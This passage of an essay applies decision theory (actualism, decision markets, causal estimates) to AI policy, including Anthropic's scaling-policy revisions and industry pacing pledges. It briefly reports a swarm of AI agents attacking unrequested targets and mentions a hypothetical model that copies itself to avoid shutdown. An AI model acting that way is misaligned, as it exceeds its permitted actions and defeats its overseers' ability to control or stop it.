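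Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. A conscientious colleague with the same invitation would have to do the work, while Procrastinate avoids it by being unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to recommend killing the one, although he could kill nobody on either day. They reply that ignoring what people would actually do leads to outcomes that are too bad to accept. Accepting the invitation is the first step in both the best series of acts and the worst, and Procrastinate would go on to complete the worst.

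Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think that Procrastinate ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action, and also that he ought to decline if the options are what he can do today. He can't do both, but they see no contradiction because the two verdicts come from different lists of options. He still needs to know which list to use when he answers the letter.

Lumping alternatives together can also make the wrong action come out best. Suppose that a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill somebody at home, and that if he didn't gamble he would kill somebody. If his list has only "gamble" and "don't gamble", gambling comes out best, even though going to work would be better. Listing all three actions separately avoids this problem.

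### What the agent can secure now

In *What Are Our Options?*, Douglas Portmore proposes that your options at a given time are the actions, or sets of actions, that are "scrupulously securable" by you at that time. Roughly, you can secure a course of action if you can do something now that would lead you to carry it through. The idea of securing goes back to Jordan Howard Sobel, who published an early version of actualism in 1976.

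This separates two people who both fit the story of Procrastinate. The first would not write the review whatever he resolved today, because none of his resolutions would last until the deadline. He can't secure "accept and write", so he should decline. The second would write it if he made a firm plan today, but he is inclined to accept without one and hope for the best. He can secure "accept and write", so it belongs on his list at 10, and his inclination is no excuse for declining.

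The complaint that unreliable people are excused too easily still applies to the first of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises it against Sobel's theory too. One answer is to separate two senses of "ought". Timmerman describes a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account, so a wrong act now can be advisable if it prevents a worse one later. The act can still be wrong under a separate, moral "ought". An agent comparing the outcomes its actions would cause needs the practical "ought".

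In practice Procrastinate won't know exactly which kind of person he is, so he has to estimate how likely he is to follow through. His record with past invitations is a better guide than his present enthusiasm. He can also look for ways to make himself more reliable later. Suppose that recruiting a strict co-author would raise the chance of a review to 0.7 but subtract 1 from the value of accepting. Accepting with the co-author is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, which is more than declining is worth.

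Possibilists can miss options like this. In an example from the encyclopedia, Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving. If he plays video games tonight, he will spend the money on more games. Since he *could* play tonight and still give tomorrow, possibilists have to permit him to play.

### Other people's choices

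Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend what to do. Possibilists can agree that the friend should tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, explains that giving advice is itself an action, and the adviser should choose the advice that leads to the best result. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

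So even philosophers who refuse to treat Procrastinate's failure as settled when he is choosing will treat it as settled when his friend is choosing, because other people's choices aren't among an agent's options. An agent can predict those choices and perhaps influence them.

This rules out "both laboratories pause" as an action for either laboratory. One laboratory can pause, and the other may or may not do the same. In this example with invented values, each of two laboratories can pause its work on more powerful AI or race ahead. The figures are for the first laboratory:

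| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 8 | 2 |
| Race | 9 | 4 |

Mutual pausing, at 8, is twice as good as mutual racing. But suppose that the other laboratory will pause with some fixed probability q, whatever the first one does:

pause: 8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q

race: 9q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 5q

Racing is better by 2 − q, which is always at least 1. (Two laboratories that reason alike may be evidence about each other without any influence, which is a separate dispute.)

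The result can change if the second laboratory sees what the first one does before choosing. Suppose that it would pause with probability 0.2 if the first laboratory raced, and 0.8 if the first laboratory paused:

pause: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8

race: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0

Pausing is now better. It stays better as long as it raises the other's chance of pausing above 0.5, since 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.

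The break-even point depends on what the rival would do anyway. If the rival would pause with probability 0.5 even when the first laboratory raced, the first laboratory's pause would have to raise that probability above 0.75 to be the better choice. If the rival would pause with probability 0.8 or more regardless, pausing could not be the better choice however much it influenced the rival, because the expected value of racing against a rival that has probably paused is too high. With these values, a laboratory gains most from setting an example when its rivals would otherwise race.

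The 0.8 has to be P(the other pauses | do(pause)). A record of laboratories slowing down at the same time doesn't establish it, because the same frightening accident could have slowed all of them.

### Offering to pause

The first laboratory could also announce that it will pause if its rival does, and race otherwise. If it can check what the rival is doing, it never ends up pausing alone. When the rival accepts with probability q, the offer is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 4q. This is better than simply racing, which is worth 5.0, whenever q is above 0.25, half the threshold for an unconditional pause.

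If the rival faces the same values, it has a reason to accept the offer, because it would then get 8 for pausing and 4 for racing. But once the rival has paused, the first laboratory could get 9 by racing, so the rival has to consider whether the promise will hold. This is Procrastinate's problem with higher stakes. If k is the chance that the first laboratory breaks its word, pausing is worth 8 − 6k to the rival. That is more than 4 if k is below two thirds, so even a fairly unreliable promise would be enough to make pausing the better choice. The rival might also pretend to pause, so the offer is worth little without inspections.

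### Anthropic's promise to pause

The AI company Anthropic used to have a commitment closer to an unconditional pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old rules as including a commitment to pause.

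With version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic began separating what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It declines to commit to doing the latter alone. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

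In the game, this is the claim that pausing alone is worth 2 while racing together is worth 4. The case against a lone pause also depends on the claim that a pause would be unlikely to lead enough rivals to pause too. In its introduction, Anthropic argues for the first claim but doesn't estimate how likely rivals are to follow.

An appendix contains promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The second promise resembles the offer to pause if the other side does. Neither promise covers a close race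 against a careless rival, which is the situation where the game gives the strongest argument against pausing alone. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

The change also affects how far others will trust later promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But its author accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them in those terms more than a dozen times.

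The author's point implies that the old policy never guaranteed a pause. It made a pause more likely by making it embarrassing to back out, as a co-author would for Procrastinate. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A company that drops a promise may make its rivals less likely to make one, which counts against dropping it, whatever the promise was worth by itself.

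### The pacing commitments of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

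1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. It could do this because inviting evaluators in is an action it can take, at least if some evaluator is willing to come. The other steps are results it can't bring about alone, just as a donor can't complete a friendly AI alone. Anthropic can write proposals, lobby or delay its own models, but it can't make OpenAI or China agree. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

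Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged to match the first step, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he didn't endorse the whole plan. His pledge looks like a case of one company's action making another's more likely. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. OpenAI was already worried, and its own agents had caused the incident, so the essay may be only part of the reason for the pledge.

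Both companies then had trouble keeping the promise. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, and model architecture and customer data remain off limits. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. By December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were doing good things but not giving the full access they had promised.

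Anyone estimating the effect of such a pledge when it was made therefore had to consider at least full access, partial access and no access. Partial access still has some value. The second and third steps depend on companies being able to check each other. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic had argued in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

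Anthropic went further by itself at the end of November. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to research the capabilities of the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

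A six-week delay risks much less than the pause in the game. If nobody follows, Anthropic loses six weeks, and if somebody does, it learns that its example has an effect. But a small step may have little influence, and rivals can't rely on a company to continue an experiment.

### How one company might influence the rest

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks this influence works. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company can make its rivals more likely to behave well without an agreement with them. However, the evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion.

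He also accepts that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field, even as it gains more influence on its competitors. To thezvi, this means that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as into better safety practices, which is a bad trade-off if those practices are still inadequate. An estimate of what "stay in the lead and set an example" would cause has to include both effects. In the game, the influence raises the chance that the rival is careful, and the speed-up lowers the value of every entry in the table by leaving less time.

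Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice the danger in time, or why he expects to stop if he does. Actualists make the same objection to Procrastinate's acceptance. "Carry on, and stop if it becomes unsafe" has several stages, and an outside observer can't assume the whole plan will be carried out just because each stage is possible. If Anthropic had a 0.7 chance of noticing the danger in time and a 0.6 chance of stopping once it had noticed (both figures are invented), its chance of stopping in time would be 0.42.

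### What follows the first oracle

Wei Dai's worry in the 2012 thread, that an oracle is a short step from a dangerous agent, raises a similar difficulty for Armstrong. Dai thought that even if the first oracle was safe, a friendly AI would still be a long way off, because somebody would have to work out what its values should be. Once people knew how to build oracles, somebody would fail to contain one or would deliberately turn one into an agent. Building an oracle therefore seemed dangerous to him unless the builders could keep their work secret.

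Armstrong agreed that letting everyone have an oracle wouldn't work. But he thought there would be a period after the first oracle was built when people could see that superintelligence was possible and were still alive to do something about it. They might then take safety seriously, and researchers could use the oracle for experiments.

Dai asked how long this window would last, and acknowledged that the knowledge might spread more slowly than he thought, especially from a military project. Armstrong didn't say how long, but he said that oracles would help most if AI advanced at a medium speed, because a very fast advance would be dangerous anyway, and in a slow one people would have moved beyond oracles before AI became dangerous. Dai also doubted that the experiments needed a general oracle, since researchers could decide what they wanted to test and build something more limited.

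Events since then give both Armstrong and Dai some support. In his September essay, Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently as agents or do much that was worth studying for safety. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. That resembles Armstrong's window, and an alarming incident did persuade some people to take safety more seriously. But it took only about three years to get from the models of 2023 to a swarm of agents attacking outside targets, which is closer to what Dai expected. Neither was predicting this technology in particular, so the comparison is loose.

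### Putting later events into the distribution

The disagreement between Dai and Armstrong becomes easier to handle if the calculation continues past the completed oracle. Suppose that a team can build a safe oracle, and that the window before somebody builds a dangerous agent will be either long or short. The team plans to spend a long window on safety experiments but may be distracted by commercial work, as Procrastinate would be. For an action a, the chance of a good future is

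P(good | do(a)) = Σ P(window | do(a)) × P(later choice | do(a), window) × P(good | do(a), window, later choice)

The sum runs over every combination of window and later choice. Other people largely determine the first factor and the team's own future behaviour determines the second. Here are some invented figures for a team that keeps its design secret and for one that publishes it:

| What happens after the oracle | Probability if secret | Probability if published | Chance of a good future |
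|---|---|---|---|
| Long window, team does the experiments | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Long window, team does something else | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Short window | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

keep it secret: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.35

publish it: 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.15

If the chance of a good future without any oracle is 0.2, the same oracle is worth building if it is kept secret but not if it is published. With these figures, building it improves the odds only if the chance of a long window is above 0.2, so Dai was right to ask how long the window would last.

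The probability of a good future also depends on the team's own later choice. If the team were certain to do the experiments whenever it had time, the secret oracle would lead to a good future with probability 0.45. A team that relies on that figure without doing anything to ensure it will do the experiments makes Procrastinate's mistake. It could set aside money for the experiments in advance and put someone else in control of it.

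Armstrong saw no drawback in his strategy of steering other people's dangerous projects towards oracles. If such a project would otherwise leave only a 0.1 chance of a good future, even a published oracle is an improvement. Dai replied that there might be a drawback if the right thing was to persuade the project to build nothing. Another commenter worried that safety guidelines for oracles would make the problem look solved, and so make it harder to argue against building powerful AI. Persuading a project to build an oracle can easily be better than leaving it alone and still be worse than persuading it to stop, so the comparison should include all three options, along with the chance that each attempt at persuasion fails.

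## Estimating what each action would cause

A donor thinking of paying five researchers for two years needs to estimate how likely each outcome would be if they made that payment, and if they took each of the other actions on the list, including keeping the money. Only the differences between actions affect the choice. If another funder would pay the same researchers anyway, the donor's payment changes little, however good the team is.

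Each of the usual sources supplies these probabilities, P(outcome | do(action)), only on some assumption:

| Source | What it shows directly | What the agent has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | What followed when chance decided who got the action | The new case resembles the old ones, and the old ones didn't affect each other |
| Adjusted observational data | What followed when people chose the action themselves | The data cover every important confounder |
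| Records of similar projects | How often such projects finished | The new project belongs in the same group |
| Expert judgement | What informed people expect | The experts answered the causal question and forecast well |

Experiments are possible more often than funders think. A foundation with 40 good proposals and money for 20 could choose which to fund by lottery. In an invented example, 12 of the funded teams and 5 of the unfunded ones go on to produce a useful safety test, so funding seems to raise the chance of success from 25 to 60 per cent. But if the funded teams hired people away from the others, and two more of the unfunded teams would have succeeded with their staff intact, the gain is at most 25 percentage points, not 35. An experiment like this also covers only the early steps, because nobody can run a lottery among a hundred attempts to build a friendly AI and count how many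 lead to good futures.

### How often projects finish

The obvious way to estimate a project's chance of completion is to check how often similar projects were completed. Drug development is one of the best-documented examples. Regulators eventually approve roughly one in ten of the drugs that companies start testing in people. That figure excludes candidates that companies drop during cell and animal testing, so a drug still at that stage is less likely to be approved.

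Where the count starts can matter more than anything else about a record. Suppose 100 teams announce an AI project and 60 of them get funding. Of those 60, 12 finish, 24 give up and 24 are still at work. The completion rate is 12 per cent of the announced projects, 20 per cent of the funded ones and 33 per cent of the funded ones that have ended. The last figure overstates the share of whichever outcome tends to happen sooner, finishing or giving up. A donor whose money would turn an announced project into a funded one might use the 20 per cent, but only if the funded teams were no better than the others, and funders presumably tried to pick the better teams.

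A record may also measure the wrong thing. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects such as railways and bridges, has shown how many of them run over budget. A planner can use a list of finished bridges to estimate how much extra money to set aside, but not to estimate the chance that a bridge gets finished at all.

### The planning fallacy

People running a project usually expect it to go better than similar projects have gone. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Planners think about the steps of the task and how each should go, and they neglect how long similar tasks took, even when they know this.

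In the best-known experiments, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. Most finished later than they had predicted. On average, they finished later than the dates they had given for everything going as badly as possible. The researchers also found that people made more realistic predictions when they had to connect their past experience to the task, but not when they only remembered that experience. AI laboratories are very different from students writing theses, but they have the same reasons for optimism, and their desire for funding is another.

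The remedy is to start from the record of comparable projects and then adjust for what is special about the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team plans to finish in four years and expects a careless rival to finish in five. The donor finds 20 comparable projects, of which 6 took no more than 1.25 times as long as planned. That gives a starting estimate of a 30 per cent chance that the team will finish within five years, although its own schedule makes this look close to certain.

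Estimates are more optimistic for some options than for others, so correcting for optimism can change the ranking. For example, a ten-year theory programme has more steps that can be delayed than a series of meetings next spring.

### Projects without a precedent

Nobody has completed a friendly AI, so the donor could compare the project with developing drugs, running space programmes or solving open problems in mathematics. Each comparison gives a different success rate, and the records don't show which is right.

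A formula doesn't help much either. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success at the next attempt as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

After ten failed attempts, the rule gives the next one a 1/12 chance of success, or about 8 per cent. But it assumes that the attempts are alike and that every success rate was equally plausible beforehand. Most of the answer comes from the second assumption, which would have given a friendly AI a 50 per cent chance before any attempts.

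Records are more useful for the ordinary parts of an unprecedented project. Many research groups have tried to hire five specialists, keep them for two years and publish, and a donor can find out how often they succeeded. The donor has no such record for estimating whether the published theory would be good enough to build on. Estimating the two separately at least keeps the donor from treating a well-supported 80 per cent and a guess of 5 per cent as equally reliable, and the guess is better written as a range.

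### Betting on decisions

For questions of this sort, agents mostly have to rely on judgement, and the economist Robin Hanson has proposed collecting it through decision markets. People trade contracts that pay $1 if some outcome happens, with a separate market for each action under consideration. If an action isn't taken, the organiser cancels the trades in its market and returns the money. A price of 70 cents is therefore an estimate that the outcome has a 70 per cent chance if the action is taken, and the decision-maker can pick the action with the best price.

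Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy". *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) describes a system in which voters would say what they want and speculators would say how to get it. Elected representatives would oversee the later measurement of national welfare, which would settle the bets.

In 2025 the blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices give P(outcome | action), when a decision needs P(outcome | do(action)). In one example, Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they might also have heard a rumour that Denholm has decided to destroy Musk. If she fired him, the rumour would look true, and she might go on to damage Tesla. The price conditional on his firing could therefore be low even though firing him would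 help.

The same thing happens when the decision-makers have information that the traders lack. Suppose a laboratory's board will either pause a project or continue it, and has already seen the result of an internal test. The traders know every number in the table but not the test result.

| Test result | Probability | Board pauses | Accident if it pauses | Accident if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
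| Alarming | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reassuring | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Pausing makes an accident less likely whatever the test showed. But contracts that pay out on an accident would trade at

P(accident | pause) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.03) / 0.34 ≈ 0.24

P(accident | continue) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05) / 0.66 ≈ 0.07

where 0.34 and 0.66 are the overall chances that the board pauses and continues. On these prices, pausing looks more than three times as dangerous as continuing. The effects are the other way round:

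P(accident | do(pause)) = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.03 ≈ 0.11

P(accident | do(continue)) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.19

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the forum user Anders_H, had already made this argument with an imaginary American election in which futarchy picks the wrong candidate.

Hanson, who had also written about this problem, says in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't contain. He would therefore let insiders trade. If board members who had seen an alarming test could trade on it, the prices would move to 30 cents for pausing and 50 cents for continuing, and the ranking would be right. But the test result would no longer be secret, because anyone watching the market would learn roughly what it showed.

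### Letting the market choose

Hanson also suggests letting the market make the decision directly, so that the price determines the action instead of a board with private information. Dynomight's main argument is that this doesn't work either.

In a more specific version of Dynomight's example, a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20 or a 60 per cent chance of heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose a machine scans the coin first, and the organiser refunds the bet unless heads is more likely than tails. Buyers would pay up to 60 cents, because they get their money back if the chance of heads is only 20 per cent. A market of well-informed traders is a weaker version of the scanner. It tends to cancel bets that would have lost, so people pay more than the contract would be worth if the coin were certain to be flipped.

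Market prices can put the options in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that either always lands heads, with probability 0.59, or always lands tails. The organiser runs a market on whether each coin would land heads, and will flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the other market. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B because somebody may find out which kind of coin it is before the markets close. They win if B always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses, its market is cancelled and they get a refund.

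The organiser can't fix this by changing the payouts either. Dynomight proves that no payout rule makes everyone bid their true beliefs if low final prices cancel the bets. For example, two traders might both think that the price has a 50 per cent chance of ending high, and that heads would then have a 70 per cent chance. If the price ends low, one thinks heads would have a 10 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent, so their overall estimates for heads are 40 and 60 per cent. But they expect the same payouts, because a low price cancels the bets, so they bid the same.

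### A test, and Hanson's reply

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, created a real market on the two coins, in which traders would learn the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Traders soon pushed B to about 90 per cent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user tried to correct the two prices by adding more markets on them, but this did not work.

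In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices were badly biased and should not be taken at face value. He attributed the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before the decision is made. In Bailey's test, the high price for B did no harm in the end because everybody knew what B was by the time the markets closed, and the prices then matched the coins.

Dynomight had a second version in which the harm can last until the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the markets close at once. On a 2, the organiser reveals what coin B is. Any other number changes nothing, so the close is as likely to come before the news as after it. If B leads until the news arrives, its fair price x satisfies

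x = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41x)

which gives about 74 cents, against 60 for A. If the markets close before the news, the organiser flips the worse coin.

With these coins the mistake loses only one percentage point, which is hardly enough to justify the word "fundamental". But by the same equation, B would lead even if its chance of being the good coin were only 43 per cent, and an organiser would then lose 17 points. This result also counts against an argument made by a commenter on Dynomight's post, who accepted that unlikely options may be overpriced but thought the distortion would disappear before such an option could win. The commenter's example was a market in cancer treatments, one of which is cutting off a leg. Traders can safely buy that contract while they expect scans to rule the operation out, but they should sell if the operation looks likely to go ahead without scans.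 In the second coin game they don't sell, because the chance of news before the close is always enough to keep the price up.

Hanson's answer to the second game is to make waiting an option. Just before each possible decision, a market would price three choices: flip A, flip B, or decide later. If news about B were certain to arrive tomorrow, waiting would be worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, which is more than either coin is worth now. Waiting helps for the same reason as phoning the bus company before setting out for the film. Hanson's method works if the agent controls the timing and the news can't arrive between the last price and the decision.

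The newsletter argued that Dynomight's coin example was too artificial to condemn futarchy, much as an extreme case of gerrymandering doesn't condemn elections. In real decisions, it said, nobody knows the odds exactly, and secrets don't come out on a schedule. That is a fair objection to the coin example, but the example of the board and its test doesn't require exact odds or scheduled disclosure. It requires only a decision-maker who knows something the traders don't, which is normal in a laboratory.

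The newsletter also reports a later contest in which Manifold's traders used decision markets to choose their moves in rock paper scissors. Their opponent, a user called Tumbles, fixed his move before each round's markets opened and could bet in them until 12 hours before the round ended. The traders won the series 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a series half the time, so the result is very little evidence of how well the markets worked, as the newsletter more or less acknowledges.

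### Paying experts to tell the truth

Besides protecting their money, traders can try to steer the decision. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that bets on an action nobody takes have no financial effect, so a trader who pushes a price to a false value may end up losing no money.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market price implies a 60 per cent chance for A and 80 for B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70. The market rewards experts for improving its forecasts, and she can improve only A's. If she reports honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she raises A's price to 70 but pushes B's below that by pretending he is hopeless, the manager hires A and she collects her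 reward. According to the paper, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule of the usual kind can prevent this while the manager always picks the highest price.

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every action some chance of being taken and dividing the expert's score by the chance of the action the manager actually takes. In an example with invented stakes, the expert's score is $1,000 times the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, minus the same quantity for the forecast before hers. By her own beliefs, moving A from 60 to 70 per cent would earn her an average of $21.60 if A gets the job, and moving B from 80 to 65 per cent would lose her an average of $54.20 if B gets it. Under the original rules she never pays that loss, because her lie stops the manager from hiring B.

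Now let the manager hire the leading candidate with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The expert's expected earnings are

tell the truth: 0.05 × ($21.60 / 0.05) + 0.95 × $0 = $21.60

lie about B: 0.95 × ($21.60 / 0.95) − 0.05 × ($54.20 / 0.05) = −$32.60

The chances cancel, so she can't gain by changing who gets the job. Analysts also divide by the chance of the action to recover the effect of an intervention from a record of choices, as in the table of a hundred laboratories. So the method deals with hidden news as well as lies, as long as only the prices and a fair draw determine the action.

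One drawback is that, one time in twenty, the manager hires somebody with a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time when an 80 per cent candidate was available, which lowers the average chance by half a percentage point. The manager can make the worse choice rarer, but that raises the stakes. At 5 per cent, the scores for the unlikely action are 20 times their normal size, and an honest expert would owe about $5,800 if A got the job and finished late. At 0.1 per cent, the scores are 1,000 times their normal size. Chen and colleagues prove that every action must have some positive chance of being chosen, and that the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that would pass the risk to a third party.

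The decision maker may also not follow through on the draw. If it picks the worse developer, the manager would rather hire the better one, and experts who expect this have no reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues call the required behaviour "simply not credible". A government seems very unlikely to give an AI project it believes to be dangerous a one-in-twenty chance of going ahead to keep its forecasters honest.

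Hanson's version would do less harm. He suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that the market would otherwise have adopted, since failing to make a good change usually does less damage than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens with one may stay biased. A reader of his post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They probably would, because otherwise the rejected proposals would include both good ones rejected at random and bad ones rejected by the market.

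Two limits would remain even with perfect incentives. Chen and colleagues assume that the experts don't care which action the manager takes, but the people who know most about an AI laboratory often own shares in it or in a rival. And a contract that pays out if humans go extinct can't reward a correct forecast, because nobody would be alive to collect.

Dynomight still wants more of these markets, as long as people treat the prices like observational statistics. Before using a price, the donor would therefore need to ask who will make the decision and what they know.

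### Reading forecasts of AI risk

Surveys of AI researchers typically ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Each answer is an overall probability that already includes what the respondent expects governments, companies and donors to do. It therefore shows how serious the respondent thinks the problem is, but not what any one action would change.

Other forecasts are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked forecasters which nearer-term events would most change their estimates of AI risk. The answers help explain why people disagree, but they don't show what to do. If evaluators discovered a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, many forecasters would raise their estimates, but preventing the evaluators from looking wouldn't make anyone safer.

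Conditional forecasts about policies are easier to misread, because the event they are conditional on sounds like an action. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe overall, 4 per cent if the leading countries sign a treaty and 12 per cent if they don't. (These figures are consistent if the chance of a treaty is one in four.) The 8-point gap isn't the effect of the treaty, because countries that managed to sign one would probably be getting on better and taking the danger more seriously, and both would lower the risk even without a treaty.

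The 8-point gap is even further from the effect of anything the donor could do. Suppose a lobbying campaign would raise the chance of a treaty from 25 to 26 per cent. If the treaty caused the whole gap, the campaign would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 × 0.08, or 0.08 percentage points. If the treaty caused half the gap, the reduction would be 0.04 percentage points. Given the stakes, that could still be an excellent use of money, but a donor who took the 8 points as the campaign's effect would overestimate it by a factor of a hundred or more.

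A better question names the actor, the action, the alternative and the date. For example, a donor could ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss on 1 January decides whether this team gets its two years of salaries or the money stays in the bank, and then ask for the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 in each case. Because the toss is random, forecasters have no reason to treat the payment as a sign that the team is good. Their answers may still be poor, and rounding could easily hide such a small difference. It may be more practical to ask how likely the team is to publish something useful with and without the money, and how much such a publication would change the chance of a catastrophe.

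## Calculating the outcome distribution of each action

A donor who has estimated how likely a project is to finish, and what would probably follow if it did, still has to put the two estimates together. One way is to list how the project could end and average over the endings. Writing s for the ending,

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × P(o | s, do(a))

where the sum runs over the endings. The first factor is the chance that the project ends in a particular way if the agent takes action a. The second is the chance of outcome o once it has ended that way. The endings mustn't overlap, and between them they must cover everything that could happen to the project.

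Three outcomes are enough to describe how an AI project might end. The team may complete its design, abandon the work, perhaps because the money ran out or a rival finished first, or wrongly believe that it has completed the design and switch on a machine that doesn't match it. This third outcome is different from Armstrong's worry that a completed oracle might be unsafe. The false completion needs its own entry because a team that thinks it has finished has little reason to hold the machine back.

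The second factor still contains do(a) because the same ending can have different consequences after different actions. An abandoned oracle project may leave a half-built machine that somebody else can finish, while an abandoned friendly AI project may leave only papers. The example below ignores this difference to keep the numbers manageable.

### Attempting each machine

Suppose that an agent can start either a friendly AI project or an oracle project. All the figures are invented. The endings have these probabilities:

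| Ending | Friendly AI attempt | Oracle attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Abandoned | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Wrongly believed complete | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The future may turn out good, flawed or catastrophic. A flawed future is one that people survive but that falls well short of what they could have had. The chances depend on the ending:

| After this ending | Good | Flawed | Catastrophic |
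|---|---|---|---|
| Completed friendly AI | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Completed oracle | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Abandonment | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| False completion | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

For the good outcome, the formula gives

attempt a friendly AI: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.205

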